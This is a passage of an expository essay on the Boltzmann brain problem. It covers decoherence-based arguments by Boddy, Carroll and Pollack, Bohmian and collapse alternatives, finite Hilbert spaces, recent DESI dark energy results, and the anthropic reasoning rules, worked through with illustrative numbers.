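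The difficulty is worse because the phase states did not have to be chosen carefully, a point they credit to the physicist Mark Srednicki. If one starts with any set of alternatives at one time, such as "brain" and "no brain", and uses whatever they would have evolved into at each later time, the resulting histories always decohere, whatever the state of the universe. One can therefore write down a decoherent history containing a brain for the vacuum of ordinary flat space, which has no horizon and a temperature of zero. The usual count gives no Boltzmann brains there, because e^(-M/T) falls to zero as T does. Defending that count therefore requires a stricter standard for whether an event occurs than its presence in a decoherent history.

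Boddy and colleagues suggest dividing the world into a macroscopic system and an environment, and counting an event only when the system branches relative to that environment. The system must branch into "pointer states", the states that survive constant contact with the environment. For large objects, these are states with a definite position. Boddy and colleagues say a system in equilibrium fails this test because its pointer states still interfere, even though its density operator separates cleanly into states of definite energy.

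The proposal depends on an objective way to separate system from environment. Boddy and colleagues think the laws of physics might supply one, perhaps by requiring the environment to hold many copies of the record of each event. They call this a conjecture and say it needs more work, including on why it would be the right procedure. They also consider accepting only histories that obey classical equations of motion, but that doesn't rule out the oscillator's phase histories, which look just like those of a classical particle swinging back and forth.

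The reply defeats the inference from "a decoherent history contains a brain" to "a brain exists", but it does not establish that no brain exists. A decoherent set without motion is no better evidence about whether anything happens than a set with motion. The reply also deals only with the oscillator, although Lloyd cites a large literature on thermal states in which more familiar quantities, such as the position of a grain jostled by molecules or the density of a fluid, fluctuate along decoherent histories. These quantities are close to what Boddy and colleagues would count as macroscopic. Everyone agrees that a grain of dust jitters in a warm room, but the room is part of a universe far from equilibrium. The dispute is about whether the grain would also jitter in a universe whose total state is stationary, and the 2015 reply gives a criterion for that case without applying it in detail.

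Boddy and colleagues conclude by suggesting that they have at least shifted the burden of proof onto those who think Boltzmann brains are a general problem. They also note that Boltzmann brains are an unwelcome feature of a theory. That is a good reason to look for a way to avoid them, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The paper shows that the usual count of Boltzmann brains relies on an assumption about what is real, but the alternative it proposes also relies on one.

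Others had already doubted Boltzmann brains for reasons connected with decoherence. Boddy and colleagues list J. Richard Gott (2008), Matthew Davenport and Ken Olum (2010) and Scott Aaronson (2013).

### Time measured by a clock inside the system

In 1983, Don Page and William Wootters proposed another way to find change in a stationary state. Imagine a universe that contains only a clock and a ball, in a superposition of "clock at 1, ball on the floor", "clock at 2, ball in the air" and "clock at 3, ball on the table". The superposition as a whole never changes, but the ball's position depends on the clock's reading, so anyone inside who used the clock to tell the time would see the ball move.

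In a footnote, Boddy and colleagues accept that such an effective time can be defined in a stationary state. All of its moments are present at every moment of ordinary time, so on this view a large number of Boltzmann brains exist at every instant in a spacetime where nothing seems to happen. The same would hold for flat space, which conflicts with the usual idea that the fluctuations come from the de Sitter temperature. They say this kind of evolution is fundamentally different from the one they study, but do not discuss it further.

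In one standard approach to quantum gravity, the wave function of the whole universe obeys the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, which does not contain time, so the total state is static. If nothing can happen in a static state, then nothing ever happened in such a universe, including the Big Bang. Boddy and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the quantum state evolves in an ordinary external time. Their conclusion therefore depends on that assumption as well as on the many-worlds view.

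Supporters of many worlds disagree about whether anything happens in a stationary state. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka, 2015) reports that the philosopher David Wallace, a leading defender of the view, disagrees with Carroll on this question, and cites Wallace's 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*. A 2018 talk by Tumulka with the same title as the paper repeats the point but dates the disagreement to 2014. Neither source gives Wallace's reasons.

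### Particles that stand still

Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka think the many-worlds view is ambiguous on this question and that Bohmian mechanics is not. In Bohmian mechanics, particles (or fields) have definite positions (or values) at all times, and the wave function tells them how to move. For a particle of mass m without spin, the velocity is

v = (1/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where Im takes the imaginary part and ∇ψ is the rate at which the wave function ψ changes from place to place.

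In Bohmian mechanics, particles usually don't move while the wave function is stationary, so their motion doesn't bring Boltzmann brains back. For example, the ground state of hydrogen has a wave function proportional to e^(-κr), where r is the distance from the nucleus and κ is a constant. This function is real, so the electron's velocity is zero and it stays at some random distance from the nucleus. Repeated measurements can still give the scattered results that quantum mechanics predicts, because measuring the electron's position disturbs it. Particles are also at rest in any other state of definite energy, provided that no other state has the same energy and the Hamiltonian (the operator that generates the evolution) is real.

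For de Sitter space, Goldstein and colleagues study a free, massless field. In the vacuum, the actual value of a wave in this field follows

φ(t) = φ(∞) × √(1 + k²e^(-2Ht)/H²),

where k sets the wavelength and φ(∞) is the value it ends up with. For a wave with k = H, the square root is 1.41 at t = 0, about 1.07 after one Hubble time and 1.001 after three. Shorter waves take longer to freeze, but until then they only shrink smoothly, which is much too simple a motion for a working brain.

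A real patch would not be exactly in the vacuum, and this matters more in Bohmian mechanics, where the motion at one place can depend on the wave function far away. Tumulka's 2015 theorem shows that even then, for a large class of wave functions and most starting configurations, the field eventually follows the same formula. The many-worlds argument has no equivalent result for the branches of a patch that is still settling. But the theorem applies only to a field that does not interact with anything, and such a field could not form a brain however it moved. Goldstein and colleagues "surmise" that natural Bohmian models in general have no Boltzmann brain problem.

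Goldstein and colleagues describe two views on whether a frozen brain would count as an observer. On the "optimistic" view, a brain has to function, at least briefly, so a frozen one poses no problem. On the "pessimistic" view, an arrangement of matter that encodes memories and perhaps a present thought may be enough. A single frozen brain would then be a serious problem, because it would last forever and accumulate more observer-time than all ordinary brains together.

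Even so, freezing helps the pessimist, because a frozen universe has only one arrangement, whereas a gas keeps moving into new ones forever. The chance that this one arrangement contains a brain is tiny unless space is enormous. In an infinite space it would almost certainly contain one somewhere, and the pessimist would have to conclude that the theory is wrong or that space is smaller. The optimist avoids this problem because, although working Boltzmann brains could still form somewhere in a very large universe before the freeze, ordinary brains would be far more common per unit of volume.

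In collapse theories, the wave function sometimes collapses by itself. In the best-known version, by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, every particle has a fixed chance per second of collapsing to a definite place. A stationary state would then not stay stationary, and Boddy and colleagues expect a thermal state to have real fluctuations. They have not calculated this, because there is no well-developed collapse theory for quantum fields in de Sitter space. If they are right, whether the vacuum produces Boltzmann brains depends on which version of quantum mechanics is correct.

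### Slow-roll inflation

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack also applied their reasoning to inflation, but they later changed their minds about that case. In slow-roll inflation, the field that drives the expansion, called the inflaton, rolls slowly down a slope of potential energy. In each Hubble time, the field's quantum spread grows by about H/2π, and each region grows to e³, or about 20, times its volume. In the standard treatment, the spread is a random step up or down the slope. If the field steps upward in at least one of the 20 new regions, inflation continues there, and as this repeats, inflation always continues somewhere, which is called slow-roll eternal inflation.

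In 2014 Boddy and colleagues objected that a quantum spread in the field's value does not mean the field actually jumps from one value to another. They claimed that slow-roll inflation produces no entropy, decoherence or branching, so the field just rolls down. The simplest inflation models would then not be eternal. The claim remains in the final version of the paper.

Their 2016 paper on slow-roll inflation contradicts it, because the weak link between long and short waves makes decoherence inevitable. For a wave that grew longer than 1/H some N Hubble times ago, Boddy and colleagues put the amount of decoherence at roughly

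Γ ≈ ((ε + η)/12)² × Δ² × e^(3N),

where ε and η are small numbers that describe how the expansion rate changes, and Δ² is the strength of the fluctuations, about 10^-9 for the waves we see in the microwave background. The wave has decohered once Γ is larger than 1. If ε + η is 10^-2, this takes about 12 Hubble times. If it is only 10^-5, it takes about 16. Making the link a thousand times weaker buys just four or five more Hubble times, because the factor e^(3N) grows so quickly.

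Once the waves have decohered, different branches expand at different rates, and the standard account of eternal inflation is broadly right. Inflation is still eternal if the field has more than an e^-3 (about 5%) chance of moving up the slope in a Hubble time. The delay before decoherence only slightly changes when this condition holds.

None of this applies to exact de Sitter space, where the link vanishes and Γ is zero. But the calculation includes only the disturbances that the inflaton produces and leaves out gravitational waves, which interact with one another even when the expansion rate is constant. So it gives no reason to think that the exact vacuum branches, and it doesn't rule that out either. Inflation shows that a very nearly stationary state can branch, but the 2016 calculation doesn't cover a patch that is still settling slowly toward the vacuum, as our universe would.

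## Which cosmologies escape Boltzmann brains, and what follows for anthropic reasoning

A patch of de Sitter space stops producing Boltzmann brains only if it settles down for good. Whether it can do so depends on the dimension of the Hilbert space of the whole theory, so Boddy and colleagues separate three cases:

| Cosmology | Hilbert space | What a patch does in the long run | Boltzmann brains |
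|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum fields on a fixed de Sitter background | Infinite | Settles into the Hartle-Hawking vacuum | A small, finite number |
| Horizon complementarity, with Λ > 0 in every vacuum | Finite | Keeps fluctuating and eventually recurs | An endless supply |
| Horizon complementarity, with Λ = 0 in at least one vacuum | Infinite | Becomes nearly stationary, unless it decays first | A small, finite number |

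In the last two rows, a "vacuum" is any long-lived state of empty space. String theory may allow a huge number of them, each with its own Λ.

The middle row is the case that Dyson, Kleban and Susskind studied in 2002. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack accept that Boltzmann brains form under the assumptions of that study. In 2015 Boddy and colleagues wrote that "such theories do have a Boltzmann Brain problem." They dispute whether those assumptions describe our universe.

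### Why a finite Hilbert space brings the brains back

A quantum state is a sum of terms, one for each energy level, that turn like clock hands at speeds proportional to their energies. In a system with three levels, at energies 0, 1 and √2, the first hand stands still. When the second has made 5 full turns, the third has made 7.07, so it is about 26 degrees from its starting point. That gap is 11 degrees after 12 turns of the second hand, 4 after 29, and less than 2 after 70. A system with more levels takes longer to return close to its starting state, but it always does if the number of levels is finite.

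The exact state of lowest energy is an exception, since it never changes. But a universe that began with a Big Bang isn't in that state and can't reach it, because the quantum amplitude for each energy level changes only in phase over time, not in magnitude.

In field theory, disturbances leave the patch across its horizon, but under complementarity the horizon absorbs them and eventually emits them back into the patch.

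Boddy and colleagues also use an estimate by Wojciech Zurek. In equilibrium, the leftover interference between alternatives fluctuates around an average of zero by about 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the environment's Hilbert space, so the fluctuations vanish only if d is infinite. If d is a million, they are typically about 0.001. If d is e^(10^122), they are typically minuscule but still not zero, and a patch that lasts forever has unlimited time for a rare large one.

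Even with an infinite Hilbert space, a patch can settle only if its disturbances spread out and stay away. A particle on a spring, for example, has infinitely many energy levels, but they are evenly spaced, so every state returns exactly after one period.

The third case is less certain than the first for this reason. If a vacuum with Λ = 0 exists, ours is a false vacuum that can decay into it. A bubble of the new vacuum appears by quantum tunnelling and grows at nearly the speed of light. The new vacuum is flat space, which has infinite entropy, so the full theory's Hilbert space is infinite-dimensional, and disturbances can leave the de Sitter horizon while staying inside a larger true horizon.

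Boddy and colleagues add that disturbed regions should decay faster than quiet ones, just as a particle with more energy tunnels through a barrier more easily. They present this as intuition and concede that a full understanding is lacking. As an invented example, say that quiet regions have a half-life of 10 units of time, disturbed regions have a half-life of 5, and the two start out equally common. If nothing disturbs the quiet regions again, 1/32 of them and 1/1,024 of the disturbed ones are left after 50 units, so only about 3% of the survivors are disturbed.

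### Is the Hilbert space finite?

The main reason to think that a de Sitter patch has finitely many states is that its horizon has finite entropy. If entropy counts states, a patch with entropy S has about e^S of them. (Boddy and colleagues use e^(2S), because they assign e^S states each to the interior and the horizon.) But a particle on a spring at a fixed temperature also has finite entropy, even though it has infinitely many energy levels, so the inference also requires an upper limit on energy. Black holes suggest that there is one, since too much energy in one place collapses.

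Carroll later argued for part of this view in *The Hilbert Space of Quantum Gravity Is Locally Finite-Dimensional* (2017), written with Ning Bao and Ashmeet Singh. They argue that any small region of space has a finite-dimensional Hilbert space, which is a factor of a larger Hilbert space. If they are right, quantum field theory is only an approximation, and the first row of the table holds only approximately.

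Finiteness alone doesn't bring back Boltzmann brains because, as Carroll points out, a finite system can still settle into its vacuum if it can shed disturbances into its surroundings. Recurrences become unavoidable only if the patch has no surroundings, which is the more radical claim of complementarity. In *Completely Discretized, Finite Quantum Mechanics* (2023), Carroll proposes a model in which the whole system is finite, and says that its biggest challenges come from cosmology. No observation yet shows which picture is right.

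### Is dark energy constant?

Astronomers can at least test whether Λ has changed so far. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona measures how the universe has expanded by mapping galaxies in three dimensions. In March 2025 its team reported hints of change, according to Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025). The hints came from combining DESI's map, which covers 11 billion years, with other data, and they fell short of the usual threshold for a discovery, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

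Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio w of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. To allow for change, they usually write

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, and w₀ and wₐ are numbers to fit. In July 2026 Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement of the expansion at early times. They found that the data prefer a changing w at 2.7 sigma when they combine DESI with the microwave background, and at 3.2 sigma when they add supernovae. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce preferences this strong about 0.7% and 0.14% of the time. Physicists normally ask for 5 sigma, or less than one in a million.

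Other results are mixed. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) finds that galaxy clustering in DESI's first data release agrees with a cosmological constant to within 2 sigma. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) notes that new analyses of older supernova samples have reduced the disagreement with a constant. But Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae again favours changing dark energy. The evidence for change is a serious hint, but not yet a reason to give up a constant Λ.

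Even a discovery that dark energy is fading might not settle the question of Boltzmann brains. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. Such a universe would have no eternal de Sitter phase, and so no Boltzmann brain problem under anyone's assumptions. But dark energy could also fade to a smaller positive value and stay there, which would bring the problem back.

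We can't use the formula for w to predict which will happen, because it summarises the past 11 billion years and a Boltzmann brain takes about e^(10^66) years to form. With w₀ = −0.8 and wₐ = −0.7, for example, the formula gives w = 5.5 when the universe is ten times its present size, but no known form of matter has a w above 1.

The de Sitter phase could also end because our vacuum decays. According to Carroll, this prevents Boltzmann brains only if at least about one bubble of new vacuum forms per horizon-sized volume in each Hubble time. At lower rates, the space between the bubbles grows faster than they can fill it. Decay this fast is conceivable given the measured properties of the Higgs boson. Even at that rate, the chance of a bubble reaching Earth in a given century would be about one in a hundred million.

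### A theory that undermines its own evidence

If Boltzmann brains do form in vast numbers, the usual argument is that our observations show we aren't among them. Carroll rejects this because some fluctuated observers would see exactly what we see. Checking the microwave background again doesn't help, since nearly everyone who remembers making that check would also be a fluctuation.

Carroll's own objection is that if you are a fluctuation, your knowledge of physics, your astronomical data and the reasoning that led you to the theory all came together by chance. Accepting the theory therefore removes your grounds for accepting it. Carroll, following the philosopher David Albert, calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it can't be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving it a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

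Carroll admits that this doesn't show the theory to be false. If you read in a notebook that everything in it is random scribble, you have no reason to believe that sentence or anything else in the notebook. His low prior is partly a practical decision to keep doing science.

Some recent replies reject an earlier step in the argument. Sinan Dogramaci, in *Does My Total Evidence Support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?* (2020), argues that the sceptic makes a statistical inference from "most observers like me are Boltzmann brains" to "I probably am one", and that the duty to use all our evidence blocks it. David Wolpert, Carlo Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst, in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), argue that the Boltzmann-brain argument and the usual account of the past each add an assumption about when to fix the entropy of the universe, because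 the laws governing entropy don't specify a moment. The Boltzmann-brain argument fixes it at the present and works outwards from there, while the usual account fixes it at the Big Bang.

### Are we typical?

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object to treating ourselves as random members of all observers. In their example, as Carroll retells it, biochemists have worked out that there is a 50% chance that life arose on Jupiter, and that if it did, a trillion intelligent Jovians are alive today. Since there are about 8 billion humans, a random observer in the solar system has about a 0.8% chance of being human if Jovians exist and a 100% chance if they don't. Bayes's theorem then lowers the probability of Jovians from 50% to about 0.8% without any observation of Jupiter.

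Hartle and Srednicki propose that a cosmological theory should combine a physical model with a separate assumption about which of the model's observers we might be. A theory could then model a universe full of Boltzmann brains and assume that we are ordinary observers, and our data would not count against it.

Carroll accepts the Jovian example but thinks this use of the proposal is cheating, because it selects observers by a fact they can't check. He prefers the statistician Radford Neal's approach, in which you use all your evidence and treat yourself as a random member only of the group that shares it. The number of Jovians then doesn't matter, because you know you aren't one. But you don't know that you aren't a fluctuation with your exact memories, so the Boltzmann brain problem remains.

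### An illustration with three rules

A calculation with invented numbers shows that the choice of rule can matter enormously. Suppose a fluctuating cosmology has a credence of 10^-6 and a quiet one has the rest. Each contains 10^11 ordinary observers, exactly one of whom has your evidence. The fluctuating cosmology also contains 10^40 Boltzmann brains, and 10^15 of them have your evidence by chance.

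- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as a random member of the observers that exist. It compares the share of observers who have your evidence.
- The self-indication assumption favours theories with more observers in your situation. It compares the number who have your evidence.
- A third rule, based on Neal's idea, asks only whether anyone has your evidence.

| Rule | Quiet cosmology | Fluctuating cosmology | New credence in the fluctuating cosmology |
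|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 10^-11 | 10^-25 | 10^-20 |
| Self-indication | 1 | 10^15 | 0.999999999 |
| Someone has your evidence | Yes | Yes | 10^-6 |

Self-sampling makes the fluctuating cosmology 10^14 times less credible than before, but only if you count all observers. If you count only those with your evidence, the share of counted observers who have it is 100% in both cosmologies, and your credence in the fluctuating one stays at 10^-6.

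Self-indication makes the fluctuating cosmology nearly certain. Carroll gets a weaker result because, in his version, only ordinary observers count as having our data, so self-indication just cancels the penalty from self-sampling. He sets self-indication aside because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that it lets someone dismiss a theory with fewer observers without doing an experiment (the "presumptuous philosopher" problem).

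The third rule leaves your credence in the fluctuating cosmology at about one in a million, but it doesn't rule out that you are a Boltzmann brain. Almost everyone with your evidence in that cosmology is one, so your chance of being one is also about one in a million. If you had started with even odds between the two cosmologies, the chance would be about a half.

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's argument changes the numbers that go into these rules but gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. If the argument is right and the Hilbert space is infinite, the 10^40 brains never form. Both cosmologies then contain the same observers, and the credence stays at 10^-6 under all three rules.

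How much this helps depends on how confident you are in the argument. Suppose there is a 10^-6 chance that the argument is wrong and the brains form after all. Under self-sampling, seeing galaxies reduces that chance to almost nothing, so it counts as evidence about the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Self-indication instead raises the chance to near certainty. With realistic numbers of brains, around e^(10^122), no ordinary degree of confidence in the argument would prevent this. Carroll's prior that the brains form would have to be exactly zero, not just "very close" to it.

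### Restarting inflation

Lloyd argues that even if the fluctuations are real, most brains are ordinary, because a small region is more likely to fluctuate into a new period of inflation than into a brain. Albrecht and Sorbo make the same argument. Boddy and colleagues cite later work by Albrecht as one attempt to avoid the Boltzmann brain problem in a finite Hilbert space.

Lloyd estimates the probability of a restart as

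P ≈ e^(−6πC³ℓ₀ℓ₁ − πℓ₀²),

where ℓ₀ is the distance to the horizon during the new inflation, ℓ₁ is the distance to the horizon in the old de Sitter phase, and C is a constant of about 1. The distances are in Planck lengths, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres each. The first term is the energy needed, 3C³ℓ₀, divided by the de Sitter temperature. The second is there because the energy also has to end up in the one state that inflates, and not in a random one.

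Suppose ℓ₀ is 1,000 Planck lengths, roughly the scale at which some theories unite all the forces except gravity. With C = 1, a restart needs the energy equivalent of about 0.07 grams, and the wait is around e^(10^65) years. The second term adds only about 3 million to that exponent of 10^65. A one-gram brain takes about e^(10^66) years, so restarts are overwhelmingly more common.

The condition is that a brain must take more energy to assemble than a restart does. For a one-gram brain, this requires ℓ₀ to be less than about 15,000 Planck lengths. Lloyd also counts only what happens near the path of a single observer. The usual count by volume can give different results.

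Lloyd's estimate also requires jumps to a vacuum of higher energy. Boddy and colleagues say that these jumps, like Boltzmann brains, die out when the Hilbert space is infinite. They accept that the jumps occur when it is finite, so Lloyd's argument could apply in the case where theirs fails. But his estimate makes the probability of a restart depend only on the energy of a small region. If it depends instead on the entropy of the whole patch, as Dyson, Kleban and Susskind assumed, Boltzmann brains appear before a restart does.
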